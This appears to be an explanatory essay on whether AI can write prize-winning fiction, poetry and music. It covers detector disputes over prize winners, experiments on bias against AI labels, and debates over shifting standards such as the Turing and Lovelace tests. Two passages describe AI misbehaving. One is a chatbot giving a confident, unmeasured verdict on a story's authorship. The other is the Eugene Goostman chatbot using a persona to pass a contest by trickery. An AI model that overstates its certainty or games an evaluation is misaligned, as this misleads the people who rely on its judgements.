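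Others then tested the remaining winners. According to The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026), Pangram also flagged John Edward DeMicoli's story as entirely AI-generated and Sharon Aruparayil's as partly so. Aruparayil categorically denied it. ABP Live's *The Story That May Have Been Written By ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a Pangram scientist ran the detector on all 75 regional winners since 2012 for Vara's article in The Atlantic, and that it flagged none from before 2025.

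Nazir denied using AI. He told The Observer that a chronic health condition makes it hard for him to write at a desk for long, so he dictates almost everything into his phone and edits it lightly with the keyboard.

Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, showed the story to the chatbot Claude, which replied that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", according to Newswav's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*. This is weak evidence, because a general chatbot can give a confident opinion about authorship even if nobody has measured how often such opinions are right. Rausing concluded that "perhaps we never will know". Her magazine kept the stories online pending "definite evidence", according to LBC's *Literary prize winner accused of using AI*, but decided not to publish the prize's future winners.

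The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated for a month without using AI detectors. Its director-general, Farook (2026), explains in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation had concerns about consent and ownership, and that a detector's result would not be conclusive. The foundation interviewed the five winners, examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and consulted the judges. On 22 June Farook announced that it was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Eight days later Nazir won the overall prize, and the chair of the judges, Louise Doughty, called his story "original, poetic and deeply moving".

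Drafts are better evidence than a reader's hunch because they can show a story changing over weeks, which pasted text would not. But the foundation's statement lists the kinds of evidence for all the winners together, without saying what each supplied, so outsiders have to trust its judgement. Accounts also conflict about the rules. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports the foundation as saying that all entrants had to confirm they had not used AI, while Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* says that the entry rules had no clause about AI.

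### "Shy Girl" and "The Blue Fighter"

In April 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* from bookshops after the detector Pangram rated it 78% AI-generated, according to The Week, which does not give Ballard's side. Even if the figure is accurate, it can't show whether AI wrote the first draft or someone used it to polish sentences later, or whether that person was Ballard.

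The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the £10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026 for "The Blue Fighter", a story about a boy whose family falls on hard times. Vara then reported in The Atlantic that Pangram had rated the story as AI-generated. She told the BBC that every earlier Caine winner she had tested "came out as 100% human" (Fleming, 2026, *African writing award probe finds ‘no evidence’ winning story was AI generated*). Kundizeza denied the allegation and said he had combined his family's experiences around 2002 with an idea from a poem about a father obsessed with building fish tanks.

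The organisers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that had first published the story. They also hired an independent digital forensic investigator to analyse the metadata of his drafts, which records when and how the files were made. Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026) reported on 11 November that the organisers had found "no evidence" of generative AI and confirmed his win. Kundizeza said he was relieved but that the accusation "was not necessary in the first place" (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). The prize also announced new safeguards for future entries.

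The same kind of evidence has also counted against the novelist Thélyson Orélien. His first novel won a prize from the French bookseller Fnac and then lost its place on the longlist for the Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary award, according to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a personal list of such cases. Orélien denied that a machine had generated a single sentence. His publisher, Boréal, dropped him in October 2026 after an outside review reportedly found signs of AI in the metadata of his working documents, but Boréal said it still did not know how much AI he had used.

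Many people have asked whether such accusations fall unfairly on writers who aren't white. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, calls detectors unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English. Pangram's clean results for earlier winners of the same two prizes are some evidence against a simple bias, since many of those writers came from the same countries. This evidence isn't decisive, because the older stories have been online for years and a detector's training data may include some of them as examples of human writing.

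### What a false-positive rate means for a contest

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags as AI. The Indian Express reports that Pangram puts its rate at about 1 in 10,000. The Week mentions a much weaker claim of 99% accuracy, which would allow a rate of 1 in 100. If people had written all 7,806 Commonwealth entries and the organisers had tested every one, the detector would be expected to wrongly flag fewer than one entry at the lower rate and about 78 at the higher.

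The share of accusations that are false also depends on how many entrants used AI. Suppose a contest has 1,000 entries and its detector catches 97% of the AI stories and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones:

- If 200 entries are by AI, the detector flags 194 of those and 8 human stories, so about 4% of its accusations are false.
- If only 10 are by AI, it flags about 10 of those and 10 human stories, so half of its accusations are false.

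The detector is equally good in both contests. Organisers seldom know which of the two theirs resembles, although some suspect that AI entries are common. The Korean journalist 김 (2026), in *AI가 쓴 소설 쏟아져"⋯日 신인문학상 '존폐 위기'*, relays an estimate from someone at the Japanese publisher Hayakawa that AI was used in at least two or three of every ten entries to its science-fiction contest. The contest received 1,012 entries, up from the usual 400 or so.

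Confirming a false-positive rate as low as 1 in 10,000 requires a great many human texts. Pangram flagged none of the 150 human excerpts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, but a detector that wrongly flagged 2% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample that size. The excerpts also came from graduates and students of American writing programmes, so they provide little evidence of how Pangram would perform on the work of a Trinidadian who dictates into his phone.

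Random errors are still a poor explanation for Pangram flagging three of the five Commonwealth winners. Even if it wrongly flagged one human story in twenty, it would flag three or more of the five by chance only about once in 900 contests. Either the detector was right about at least some of them or its mistakes had a common cause. A common cause is possible, because one panel chose all five winners and may have favoured a lyrical style that the detector mistakes for AI writing. That style could also be recent, since people who read a lot of AI prose may pick up its habits, which would explain why the older winners passed.

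Researchers could test these explanations by supervising Caribbean, African and South Asian writers as they write or dictate new stories, then running the detector on those stories. Until somebody does this, Pangram's result is enough reason to ask a writer for drafts, but not to take away a prize.

A detector's failure to flag a text proves even less. Pangram flagged 97% of the AI excerpts produced by ordinary prompting but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models, and GPTZero, another detector, flagged none of the fine-tuned excerpts. Someone who had fine-tuned a model would probably have escaped detection.

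### Why a disputed story can't settle the question

A prize-winning story refutes the claim that AI will never write one only if somebody can show that AI wrote it. Nazir and the foundation maintain that he wrote "The Serpent in the Grove", in which case its success has nothing to do with AI. If AI wrote it, the claim is false, and the story convinced judges who had turned down thousands of human stories. The praise is the same either way, so it doesn't show who wrote the story. The case also differs from the Turing test, to which Mollick compares it, because in a real test somebody knows which participant is the machine.

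The foundation cleared five writers, but that doesn't support the sceptics either, because a human winner does not show that a machine couldn't have won.

Admissions of AI use are better evidence than accusations if they are specific. Brittle Paper reports that the day after Philippe Jaenada won the 2026 Goncourt, he admitted using AI, which could mean anything from checking a date to generating a chapter. Rie Kudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024, first guessed that about 5% of her novel *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* involved ChatGPT. According to Yu, she later reduced this to about one page of 143, where she had consulted its output for the replies of an AI character. One page of such dialogue is weak evidence that AI can write a novel, though her first estimate made the book sound like a collaboration with ChatGPT.

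### Contests that permit AI

Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award, for very short fiction with a scientific idea, has accepted entries by AI since it began in 2013. Its organiser, the newspaper company Nikkei, requires only that a non-human entrant have a guardian or agent who can be contacted. According to Bouhadjera's *Écrire avec une IA* (2026), people who use AI must also declare it, keep their prompts and the generated text, and rework that text before submitting it. They may not use a model trained without permission on a particular author's work, or name an author in a prompt, so the method that worked best in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment would be against the rules.

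For the 13th award, Nikkei counted 491 partly AI-made entries out of 2,107, up from 93 out of 1,657 the year before. Three of the four winners in the general division, including the Grand Prix winner, had used AI. If AI made no difference to an entry's chances, three or more of the four winners would have used it only about 4% of the time. But four winners is a very small sample, and better writers may be more willing to use AI or to admit it.

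Writers who "used AI" also relied on it to very different degrees. According to Yu, the Grand Prix winner, who writes as Shamizui, seems to have used it only to invent the name of a disease. Rino Takinouchi started from ChatGPT's output, then corrected its muddled pronouns and broken logic and changed the ending. En Shijima said the process felt more like choosing than writing. Kamome Ashizawa, an earlier winner, made 101 stories with AI in three weeks for the 2022 award. AI wrote most of the text in a hundred of them, but Ashizawa wrote most of the one that won a prize.

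Bouhadjera reports that the judges admitted they had trouble telling human texts from those made with AI. In 2016, a story that a Japanese research project wrote with an AI passed the first round but did not reach the final. The contest's disclosures make such progress much easier to follow than accusations do, although they still depend on entrants telling the truth. Nikkei announced on 30 November 2026 that the award would end with its 14th edition, so there will be only one more set of winners. It said the award had fulfilled its original purpose to a certain extent.

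A less famous Chinese contest came closer to a blind test. In 2023 Shen Yang entered a science-fiction story, "The Land of Machine Memories". AI generated the title, prose and pen name over 66 rounds of prompting. The organiser knew this but did not tell the judges, who gave the story a second prize. The standard was modest. Yu notes that 18 stories shared second prize and 90 of about 200 entries won something. But unlike in Nazir's case, nobody disputes the text's authorship.

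### Poems, short fiction and novels

AI has written poems that many ordinary readers prefer to famous ones, so the claim that it would never write a convincing poem, even with help, no longer holds. Yu also lists a collection that won Slovakia's annual prize for the best original book of poetry in 2021. Two people trained an early language model, GPT-2, on 2,108 Slovak works, then selected and lightly edited its poems. Porter and Machery asked ordinary readers, so it is still unknown whether experienced readers of poetry would choose a machine's poems in a blind test.

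The claim that AI could never write convincing short fiction, even with people's help, also no longer holds. Trained readers preferred excerpts from fine-tuned models to those written by their own colleagues, and Shen's story convinced judges who did not know its origin. The claim that AI will never write a complete story as good as the best human ones still stands, since neither a 450-word excerpt with a ready-made plot nor a shared second prize comes near that standard. It is still unclear whether AI can write a convincing story unaided, because Chakrabarty and colleagues' models wrote the sentences themselves but were given the plots.

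None of these blind readings used a whole novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that language models could not yet keep a narrative coherent, well written and well plotted over thousands of words without help, but that it was "merely a matter of time" before they could. People can already work around this by generating short passages and steering the model from one to the next.

The best evidence from a longer work is a Japanese web novel about an office worker who tidies up in a fantasy world. Automaton's *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize* reports that it won both the Grand Prize and the readers' award in a 2025 contest run by the publisher AlphaPolis. The author said that AI had made most of it, and AlphaPolis then cancelled the printed edition and the manga version. The claim that no mainly AI-made novel would ever win over readers therefore no longer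 holds, at least for light popular fiction. It has not been disproved for novels that literary critics would rank with good human ones. *Shy Girl* is not a counterexample unless somebody establishes how it was written. Orélien's prize-winning novel is not one either, because its publisher does not know how much of it AI produced.

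## How learning that a machine made it changes what people value

AlphaPolis cancelled the printed edition of its prize-winning fantasy novel after the author said that AI had made most of it, although the story had not changed. Learning where a work came from can lower people's opinion of it, either because they start to care about different qualities or because they give it lower marks for the qualities they already cared about.

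Suppose a reader judges stories half on their prose and half on their sincerity, and gives one story 6 out of 7 for each. When she learns that a program wrote it, she lowers her mark for sincerity to 4, so the overall score falls from 6 to 5 (½ × 6 + ½ × 4). This is a label effect, and her criteria haven't changed. Another reader weighs the two equally at first and gives the story 6 for prose and 4 for sincerity, so his overall score is also 5. After reading about how well machines now write, he decides that sincerity should count for three quarters, which lowers his score to 4.5 (¼ × 6 + ¾ × 4). His criteria have changed, though he has learned nothing new about the story.

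### An article about AI and an article about trees

The best-known experiments on shifting criteria are by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who worked together at Stanford. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they had noticed that when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, people tended to turn the conversation to what AI couldn't yet do. Psychologists have long argued that people define their own group by contrast with other groups. Santoro and Monin wondered whether people saw AI as one of those other groups, and would therefore revise their idea of what makes someone human as machines improved.

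In five studies published in 2023, with 5,111 participants in all, researchers began by listing twenty human attributes. They thought that people share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and that the other ten are distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. To check this sorting, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each attribute. People rated humans higher on all twenty, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

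For the main test they split about 800 people into two groups. One read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human. The group that read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than the other group did. Simmons doesn't say how large the difference was, and in a sample this size even a small one can be statistically significant.

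Santoro and Monin then ran separate studies to test whether any article that makes a non-human thing seem rather human would have the same effect, and whether participants had guessed what the researchers hoped to find and gone along with it. In another study, they told people only that AI was improving. Monin told Simmons that the distinctive attributes gained importance every time the researchers mentioned advances in AI. This is good evidence that reading about those advances caused the change, because the researchers decided who read what. But participants gave their ratings soon after reading, so the studies don't show whether the change lasts.

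One of Santoro and Monin's predictions failed. They had expected people who read about AI to play down the attributes that machines share, but these people considered logic just as essential to being human as other participants did. Santoro and Monin call their finding the "AI Effect", which is confusing because in the older AI effect, people stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. Their participants still considered machines' abilities essential to being human, but gave more weight to other attributes. Someone who reacted to AI music in this way would still think that composing takes talent, but would care more than before whether the composer had felt anything.

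Applying this to music is a guess, since the list of twenty includes neither making art nor being creative. On the website of SPSP, a society for social psychologists, Santoro and Monin write that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They leave open whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened.

### Art forums, reviews and two sculptures

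The preprint *Moving the Goal Posts* examines how people judge art made by humans, using discussions in Reddit's art forums and critics' reviews on Artnet, an art-market website. After the release of ChatGPT, the forum users and critics gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI, relative to criteria that do. The criteria that don't apply to AI presumably include the story of an artist's life, while those that do include skilful use of colour.

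A comparison like this can show that the discussion changed, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT changed it. ChatGPT produced only text when it came out in late 2022, and image generators such as DALL-E 2, which had appeared earlier that year, may have had more influence. The forums' membership may also have changed. If a forum has 60 members who care most about technique and 40 who care most about the artist's life, and 20 of the 60 leave to make AI pictures, the share who care most about the artist's life rises from 40% to 50% without anyone changing their mind.

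The preprint's preregistered experiment avoids both problems. Some participants evaluated an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one, while others evaluated only human-made sculptures. Those who had seen the AI-made sculpture gave more importance to criteria that apply less to AI when they judged the human-made one, and the exposure to AI art probably caused this shift. It is unclear whether they had revised their idea of good sculpture or were responding to the contrast. Someone who has just looked at a machine's sculpture is bound to notice that a person carved the next one, but may not care about that a week later.

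*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports that people devalued art labeled as AI-made even when they said they couldn't distinguish it from human art. As the title suggests, human work can then seem more creative by comparison, even if people's idea of creativity hasn't changed.

### The same story under two names

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by Raj, Berg and Seamans in the Journal of Experimental Psychology: General, reports the largest set of experiments on how labeling writing as AI-made affects readers' judgments of it. The 16 preregistered experiments ran between March 2023 and June 2024 with 27,491 participants. In most of them, all participants read a poem or short story by ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers that an AI had written it and others that a person had, such as a participant in an earlier study. Readers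 then rated the text, often for quality, creativity and enjoyment on a scale from 1 to 7.

The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A story that would otherwise score 5 out of 7 would get about 4.7. *The authenticity penalty*, a trade-magazine article about the research, reports that the effect was negative and statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments, with an average Cohen's d of 0.24. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings.

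A d of 0.24 is small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader who believes a person wrote the story has about a 57% chance of rating it higher than a random reader who believes an AI wrote it. The other 43% or so of the time, the second reader rates it higher. The penalty is real, but it doesn't support the claim that nobody will value a work once they know a machine made it.

Raj and his colleagues tried repeatedly to remove the ratings penalty for texts labelled as AI-written. They had people read articles about AI's impressive emotional or intellectual abilities, and gave the program a name and a gender. Neither reliably reduced the penalty. In an experiment with 3,590 people, they asked some to judge a text as art and others to judge its coherence and objective quality, and the penalty was about the same in both groups. This is some evidence that a label can lower ratings even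 when the criteria are fixed, though people don't always use the criteria they are given.

The penalty also applied to human writing. The researchers took five stories that had won a Writer's Digest competition between 2018 and 2022 and told some readers that an AI had written them, and those readers found the stories less appealing. Readers who heard that a person had written the stories with an AI model marked them down by almost exactly the same amount. An author who used AI only a little might therefore lose as much by admitting it as one who used it for everything, which is a good reason not to disclose it. However, the label didn't specify how much the AI had done, and that may matter. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024), ratings of essays and stories fell especially when people learned that AI had generated new content, and readers often disagreed more with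 one another.

The researchers' preferred explanation is that the AI label makes a text seem less authentic. In eight of the experiments they asked how authentic the text seemed, and people who believed an AI had written it rated it lower. The label lowered evaluations by 0.327 points, of which 0.292, or about 89%, was associated with lower perceived authenticity. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers varied the label but only measured authenticity, so people who disliked a text for some other reason may have called it inauthentic too. Many readers may also take "authentic" to mean little more than "by a person", in which case the explanation partly repeats the finding.

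In an early experiment, reported in the preprint *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), the same three researchers had 1,383 Americans read short texts by ChatGPT about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the *Mona Lisa*, half of them factual and half fiction. Whether people thought ChatGPT or "an author" had written the texts made no significant difference to their ratings. In a second experiment, with 1,342 people and poems about subjects such as regret, the AI label lowered ratings (d of 0.14 to 0.18), mainly for poems in the first person. The researchers suggested that readers might object only when a machine imitates human experience, and that the effect might fade as people got used to AI.

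Over the full series of experiments, the penalty didn't depend consistently on how human the subject was or on how familiar readers were with AI tools, so neither suggestion from March 2023 held up. The experiment without a penalty is apparently the pilot, which the final paper leaves out because it included non-fiction. Including it gives similar overall results.

Raj also cautioned Dolan, for *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), that the experiments didn't measure the quality of AI writing, since every comparison used the same text. Dolan adds that the participants came from an online platform whose members tend to be fairly comfortable with technology.

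### Music with the label switched

Studies of music have variously found that people value a piece less, the same or more when they are told a machine made it. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, asked whether an AI label makes listeners less likely to imagine a story. They played eight one-minute piano pieces to 300 American adults. Four were by composers such as Mozart and Ravel, and the other four were by AIVA, a composing program that had used the human pieces as models. While each piece played, the screen showed "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", and the label was false half the time.

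Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the pieces labelled as human-made and 50% of those labelled as AI-made. They also found their stories slightly less engaging when the piece had the AI label, rating them 3.23 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.42 for the human label. Whether a human or an AI had actually composed the piece made no clear difference to either result. These effects are small, and imagining a story is only one of the things people enjoy in music. Wu and Holmes also ran two smaller experiments that described the supposed composer at greater length. These found differences in the same direction, but the results were mostly inconclusive.

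Their experiment with labels also shows the direction of the influence. In an earlier study, Wu and Holmes had 99 people listen to music without labels and guess who composed it. People imagined more stories for pieces they thought were by a person, but they may have thought so because the pieces had moved them. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) reports that, among listeners who had no labels and preferred the AI version of a calm piece, 94.1% believed that a person had composed it. They too might have believed this because they liked the piece, rather than liking it because they believed this. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that assigns the labels.

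An experiment in Singapore had the opposite result. Suqi Chia and colleagues played eight pop songs made with Suno to 64 university students and labelled half the songs as human-composed (Hedrih, 2025, *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias*). The students reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy for songs with the AI label. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026), a review of 18 listening studies, notes that most of the students' other ratings didn't differ. The sample is small, and all the songs came from one prompt, "pop genre, happy and chill", so this is hardly evidence that people in general prefer AI music. It does count against the claim that an AI label always makes listeners respond less favourably.

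Genre may explain some of the disagreement. In *AI composer bias*, people who were told that an AI had composed a piece liked it less if it was classical but not if it was electronic, a genre they already associated with machines. He and Sun also describe an experiment in which 120 people heard identical recordings of classical piano and liked the playing less when they thought the performer was an autonomous AI piano rather than a human pianist. The label may not disappoint listeners of electronic music and cheerful pop if those genres already sound like something a computer could make.

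Part of what looks like a penalty for AI may be a bonus for the label it is compared with. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), 178 people heard music labelled as AI-generated, music labelled as a soundtrack or music with no label. Their average liking was 2.87 for the AI label, 2.89 for no label and 3.15 for the soundtrack label. Compared with no label, the AI label made almost no difference, while the soundtrack label raised liking, perhaps because it implies a human composer or reminds people of films they love. Most labelling experiments compare only "AI" with "human", so they can't distinguish such a bonus from a penalty for AI.

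People can be much more negative about AI music in general than about a song they have just heard. Researchers at the University of Dayton found that 88% of consumers preferred human-made music in the abstract, but this preference disappeared within a minute of listening. Asking people only whether they want AI music would therefore exaggerate how much an AI label affects their enjoyment.

### When the label changes the criteria too

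*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), a meta-analysis by De Rooij, combines 191 effect sizes from experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024 into overall estimates, according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep*. Labelling a picture as AI-made had small negative effects on what people perceived in it, how they felt about it and how much they valued it. The effect on judgements about its meaning was moderate. Results varied widely between studies, and De Rooij concludes that the bias is unlikely to be a permanent feature of how people see art.

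The size of the bias also varied with age, which De Rooij takes as a sign of a shift between generations. That may be right, but people's views of AI art might also change as they get older, and comparing people of different ages at one time can't separate the two effects.

The meta-analysis concerns ratings, but a label could also change what people count as a merit. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in many different styles. Human judges favoured texts with a human label by 13.7 percentage points. They also praised features in texts labelled as human that they criticised in texts labelled as machine-made. For example, a judge might find an odd repetition daring if told that Queneau wrote it, but take it for a malfunction if told that a program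 did.

The two processes overlap here, because the label changed the ratings partly by changing the criteria. But a judge who excuses oddities in people and not in machines is using two standards at once, and may have done so for years, which isn't quite the same as changing the standard.

Some people mark down AI work because they think only humans can be creative. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* describes four experiments by Millet and colleagues in which people compared two artworks, one of them supposedly by an AI. In one experiment, only people who held such beliefs about creativity showed a bias against the AI work. In two music experiments mentioned by He and Sun, the effect was likewise stronger among listeners who regarded creativity as uniquely human. These are the people most likely to make a claim about what AI can never do. Someone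 who has always believed that art needs a human maker is applying an old standard, rather than moving the goalposts, when they give a machine's picture a low mark.

People may also object to AI art without finding it less attractive. In experiments that Scientific American describes, learning how AI art is made affected people's ethical judgements but not how appealing they found the pictures. Hearing that some of the art had been exhibited, sold or praised did not make it more morally acceptable to people who had learned how it was made. People whose objection is ethical have no reason to drop it when a machine's work succeeds on the charts or in a competition, and keeping it doesn't mean they have changed their standard of quality.

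### Asking the same people twice

None of these experiments shows that people who once said AI could never do something later changed their own standard. Santoro and Monin compared people who had read about AI with people who had read about trees. They didn't ask what participants had thought beforehand, and no participant had committed to a test that a machine then passed. The label experiments don't even require participants to have held a view about AI's limits.

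Repeating an experiment over time doesn't show whether individuals change their standards if the participants are new each time. The penalty that Raj and his colleagues measured was fairly stable from March 2023 to June 2024, but a stable average could hide some people becoming more tolerant while others became less so. The Oxford Internet Institute has a project on how prolonged interaction with AI changes what people expect of humans, and the researchers He and Sun call for studies that follow listeners over time. Both would help show whether attitudes last, but researchers also need a record of each person's original standard to tell whether it has changed.

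Such a study would be fairly simple to run:

1. Researchers ask people what AI would have to do before they would call it creative. Someone might answer that ordinary readers would have to prefer its poems to famous ones in a blind test.
2. Some weeks later, they tell a random half of the people about a real result that meets the test they named. The other half read about something unrelated.
3. They then ask everyone the original question again, without reminding them of their first answer.

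The study needs the half who read about something unrelated, because people forget what they said and give different answers on different days. If 30% of those who heard about the result now name a harder test, and 20% of the others do too, the news accounts for only about ten of those 30 percentage points. At the end, the researchers would also need to show people their first answer and ask why they had changed it, since some might have good reasons.

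A few public figures, such as Hofstadter, have already written about their standards both before and after machines made convincing work. Hofstadter kept his standard, but he is only one person and is unusually candid.

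## When a changed standard is fair and when it is an evasion

When a machine passes a test and a critic then asks for a harder one, the critic may have noticed a real fault in the old test or may just not want to admit a mistake. Readers can often tell which by looking at what the old test was supposed to measure and what would meet the new standard.

### Passing a test without the ability

Most tests of ability are proxies. They work for people because someone who can pass the test can usually do the other things it stands for. A machine may pass in a way that no person would, as chess programs did, and then passing doesn't show that it can do those other things.

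ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, did this with sympathetic conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it, and in its best-known version it played a psychotherapist. It looked for key words in what the user typed, swapped the pronouns and turned the sentence into a question. If a user wrote "I am worried about my exams", the program could ask how long she had been worried about them. It had no information about worry or exams, but some people confided in it anyway.

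In 2014 Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that played a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced about a third of the judges at a public contest in London that it was human, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Turing Test of Computer Intelligence Is Too Easy* mentions the main criticism, that the persona excused the program's mistakes, since people expect odd answers from a teenager writing in a foreign language. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, the program answered "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It gave the same answer when he asked about an ant.

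Aaronson's questions, such as how many legs a camel has, are a good model for anyone who thinks a machine has passed a test without having the ability it tests for. They show that the ability is missing, because a boy who can chat for five minutes would know the answer. The critics also had little need to change Turing's own standard, because the organisers' pass mark was something he had meant only as a forecast. In 1950 he predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

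Not every critic can use this defence. If a critic said that a program would never write a poem that readers prefer to a famous one, the readers' preference is itself what the critic ruled out, not a sign of something else.

### What constant revision costs

A claim predicts nothing if its author rewrites it every time AI succeeds. Suppose a critic says that AI will never write a song that listeners take for a person's, then that it will never fool musicians, and then that it will never fool musicians who hear a whole album. Each version can be tested, but the critic never lets a result count against the underlying belief that machines lack something music needs.

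The critic also loses the evidence that used to support the belief. Suppose a machine had a 10% chance of passing some blind test if the critic's theory was true, and a 60% chance if a rival theory was true. A failure would have favoured the critic's theory by 90 to 40, or a little over two to one, and a pass favours the rival by six to one. If the critic says after a pass that it was equally likely under both theories, then a failure would not have favoured the critic's theory either. Similarly, someone who says that good machine poems prove nothing about creativity has to stop citing the bad ones as evidence.

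Scientists also revise their theories after failed predictions, and they are often right to. In 1970 the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called a revision progressive if it predicts something new that people can check, and degenerating if it only explains away the failure. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan does not exist, but proposing it was fair too, because it gave astronomers something to look for. It would have become an evasion if Le Verrier had responded to every failed search by claiming that Vulcan was harder to see than he had thought.

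The distinction also applies to claims about AI songs. In the Brazilian listening test, people could not reliably identify the AI song when it was paired with a random human one. A critic who replies that listeners would do better if the two songs were similar has made a new prediction, which the same test partly supported. But objecting that the listeners weren't proper music lovers only explains the result away, unless the critic says who does count and how well those people would do.

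Lakatos set no limit on how many bad revisions a theory can survive, and he thought a degenerating line of research could recover. One weak reply is therefore poor evidence that a critic is being evasive, though a long series of weak replies with no successful prediction in between is much better evidence.

### Four questions about a new standard

Lakatos's distinction is less useful for standards that don't predict anything, as many standards for art don't. Four simple questions cover those as well:

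1. Did the critic state the new standard before the machine's success?
2. Does it specify what would meet it?
3. Would the critic apply it to human work?
4. Is it still about capability, or is it now about provenance or value?

A standard proposed after a program has met the old one deserves more suspicion than one proposed before. It may still be a good standard, since people often notice a fault in a test only when a program exploits it. The objection that fooling judges proves little predates Eugene Goostman's win by thirteen years, though people who raised it afterwards may have looked like sore losers. In 2001, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci argued in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* that people who tried to build programs to pass the Turing test had turned to shallow tricks, and that the test's structure tends to "cultivate tricksters".

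Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told New Scientist's *How Creative Is Your Computer?* (2014) that the Turing test was too easy. His alternative, Lovelace 2.0, appeared after Goostman's win, but it is fairly clear what would meet it. As quoted in Slashdot's *Upgrading the Turing Test*, it requires a program to make a creative work in a genre "deemed to require human-level intelligence", and the work must satisfy constraints set by a human evaluator. The evaluator might ask for a ghost story without a ghost, told by a lighthouse keeper's dog. Today's chatbots can handle many requests like that, so anyone who adopted Riedl's standard in 2014 should now either concede or name a request they still can't handle. Besson never has to do either, because his standard of originality names no judge.

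The philosophy paper *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* describes a common picture of art in which the artist has a vision, plans how to realise it and then executes the plan. By this standard, someone who prompts an image generator may not count as an artist, because the program does the execution. But the paper points out that the *Mona Lisa* doesn't fit the picture well either, since Leonardo's vision changed over years of work and apprentices in his studio may have done much of the painting. West African griots are celebrated for their creativity, yet they largely see their work as preserving rather than generating. A critic can answer that Leonardo's apprentices were at least people. That may be a good reason to treat the cases differently, but it changes the standard from how much of the work the artist did to whether people did it.

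In November 2026 "The Adult I Dreamed Of", by an act called MEOMERU, reportedly topped the real-time, daily and weekly charts of South Korea's major music platforms simultaneously. According to IBTimes UK's *South Korea Petition Demands Ban on AI Music From Charts*, the song's two producers wrote the lyrics and developed the concept, and Suno generated the melody, arrangement and vocals. The song did much better on the charts than "Rubberz" did in America, though it also had substantial human help. The K-pop singer Kim Jae-joong criticised the recognition of AI songs on music shows and expressed sympathy for artists who spend years learning their craft. His objection is about fairness, and it would matter less if the songs were too bad to win. Someone who had predicted that no such song would top the charts could agree with him, but the prediction would still have been wrong.

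### The Lovelace Test

The Lovelace Test, which Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in the same 2001 paper, requires a program to produce an output that its designers can't explain. According to meghan elizabeth's summary in *The Lovelace Test Is Better Than the Turing Test At Detecting AI*, the designers also must not have engineered the program to produce that output, and the output can't be a hardware fluke.

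The Lovelace Test is a sensible way to rule out trickery. If Goostman's makers wrote the line about three legs themselves, they can explain it, so the program gets no credit for it. But the test applies equally to good work. David Cope knew how EMI worked and could presumably have traced a new mazurka back to its sources in Chopin. If so, EMI would fail even if pianists preferred its mazurkas to Chopin's. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a program can't make convincing music.

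Whether a language model passes depends on what counts as an explanation. Developers can describe how they trained a model and, in general terms, how it picks each word. If that is enough, no language model can pass. But developers usually can't say why the model used one metaphor rather than another. If they have to explain that too, much of what a large model writes could pass, however bad it is.

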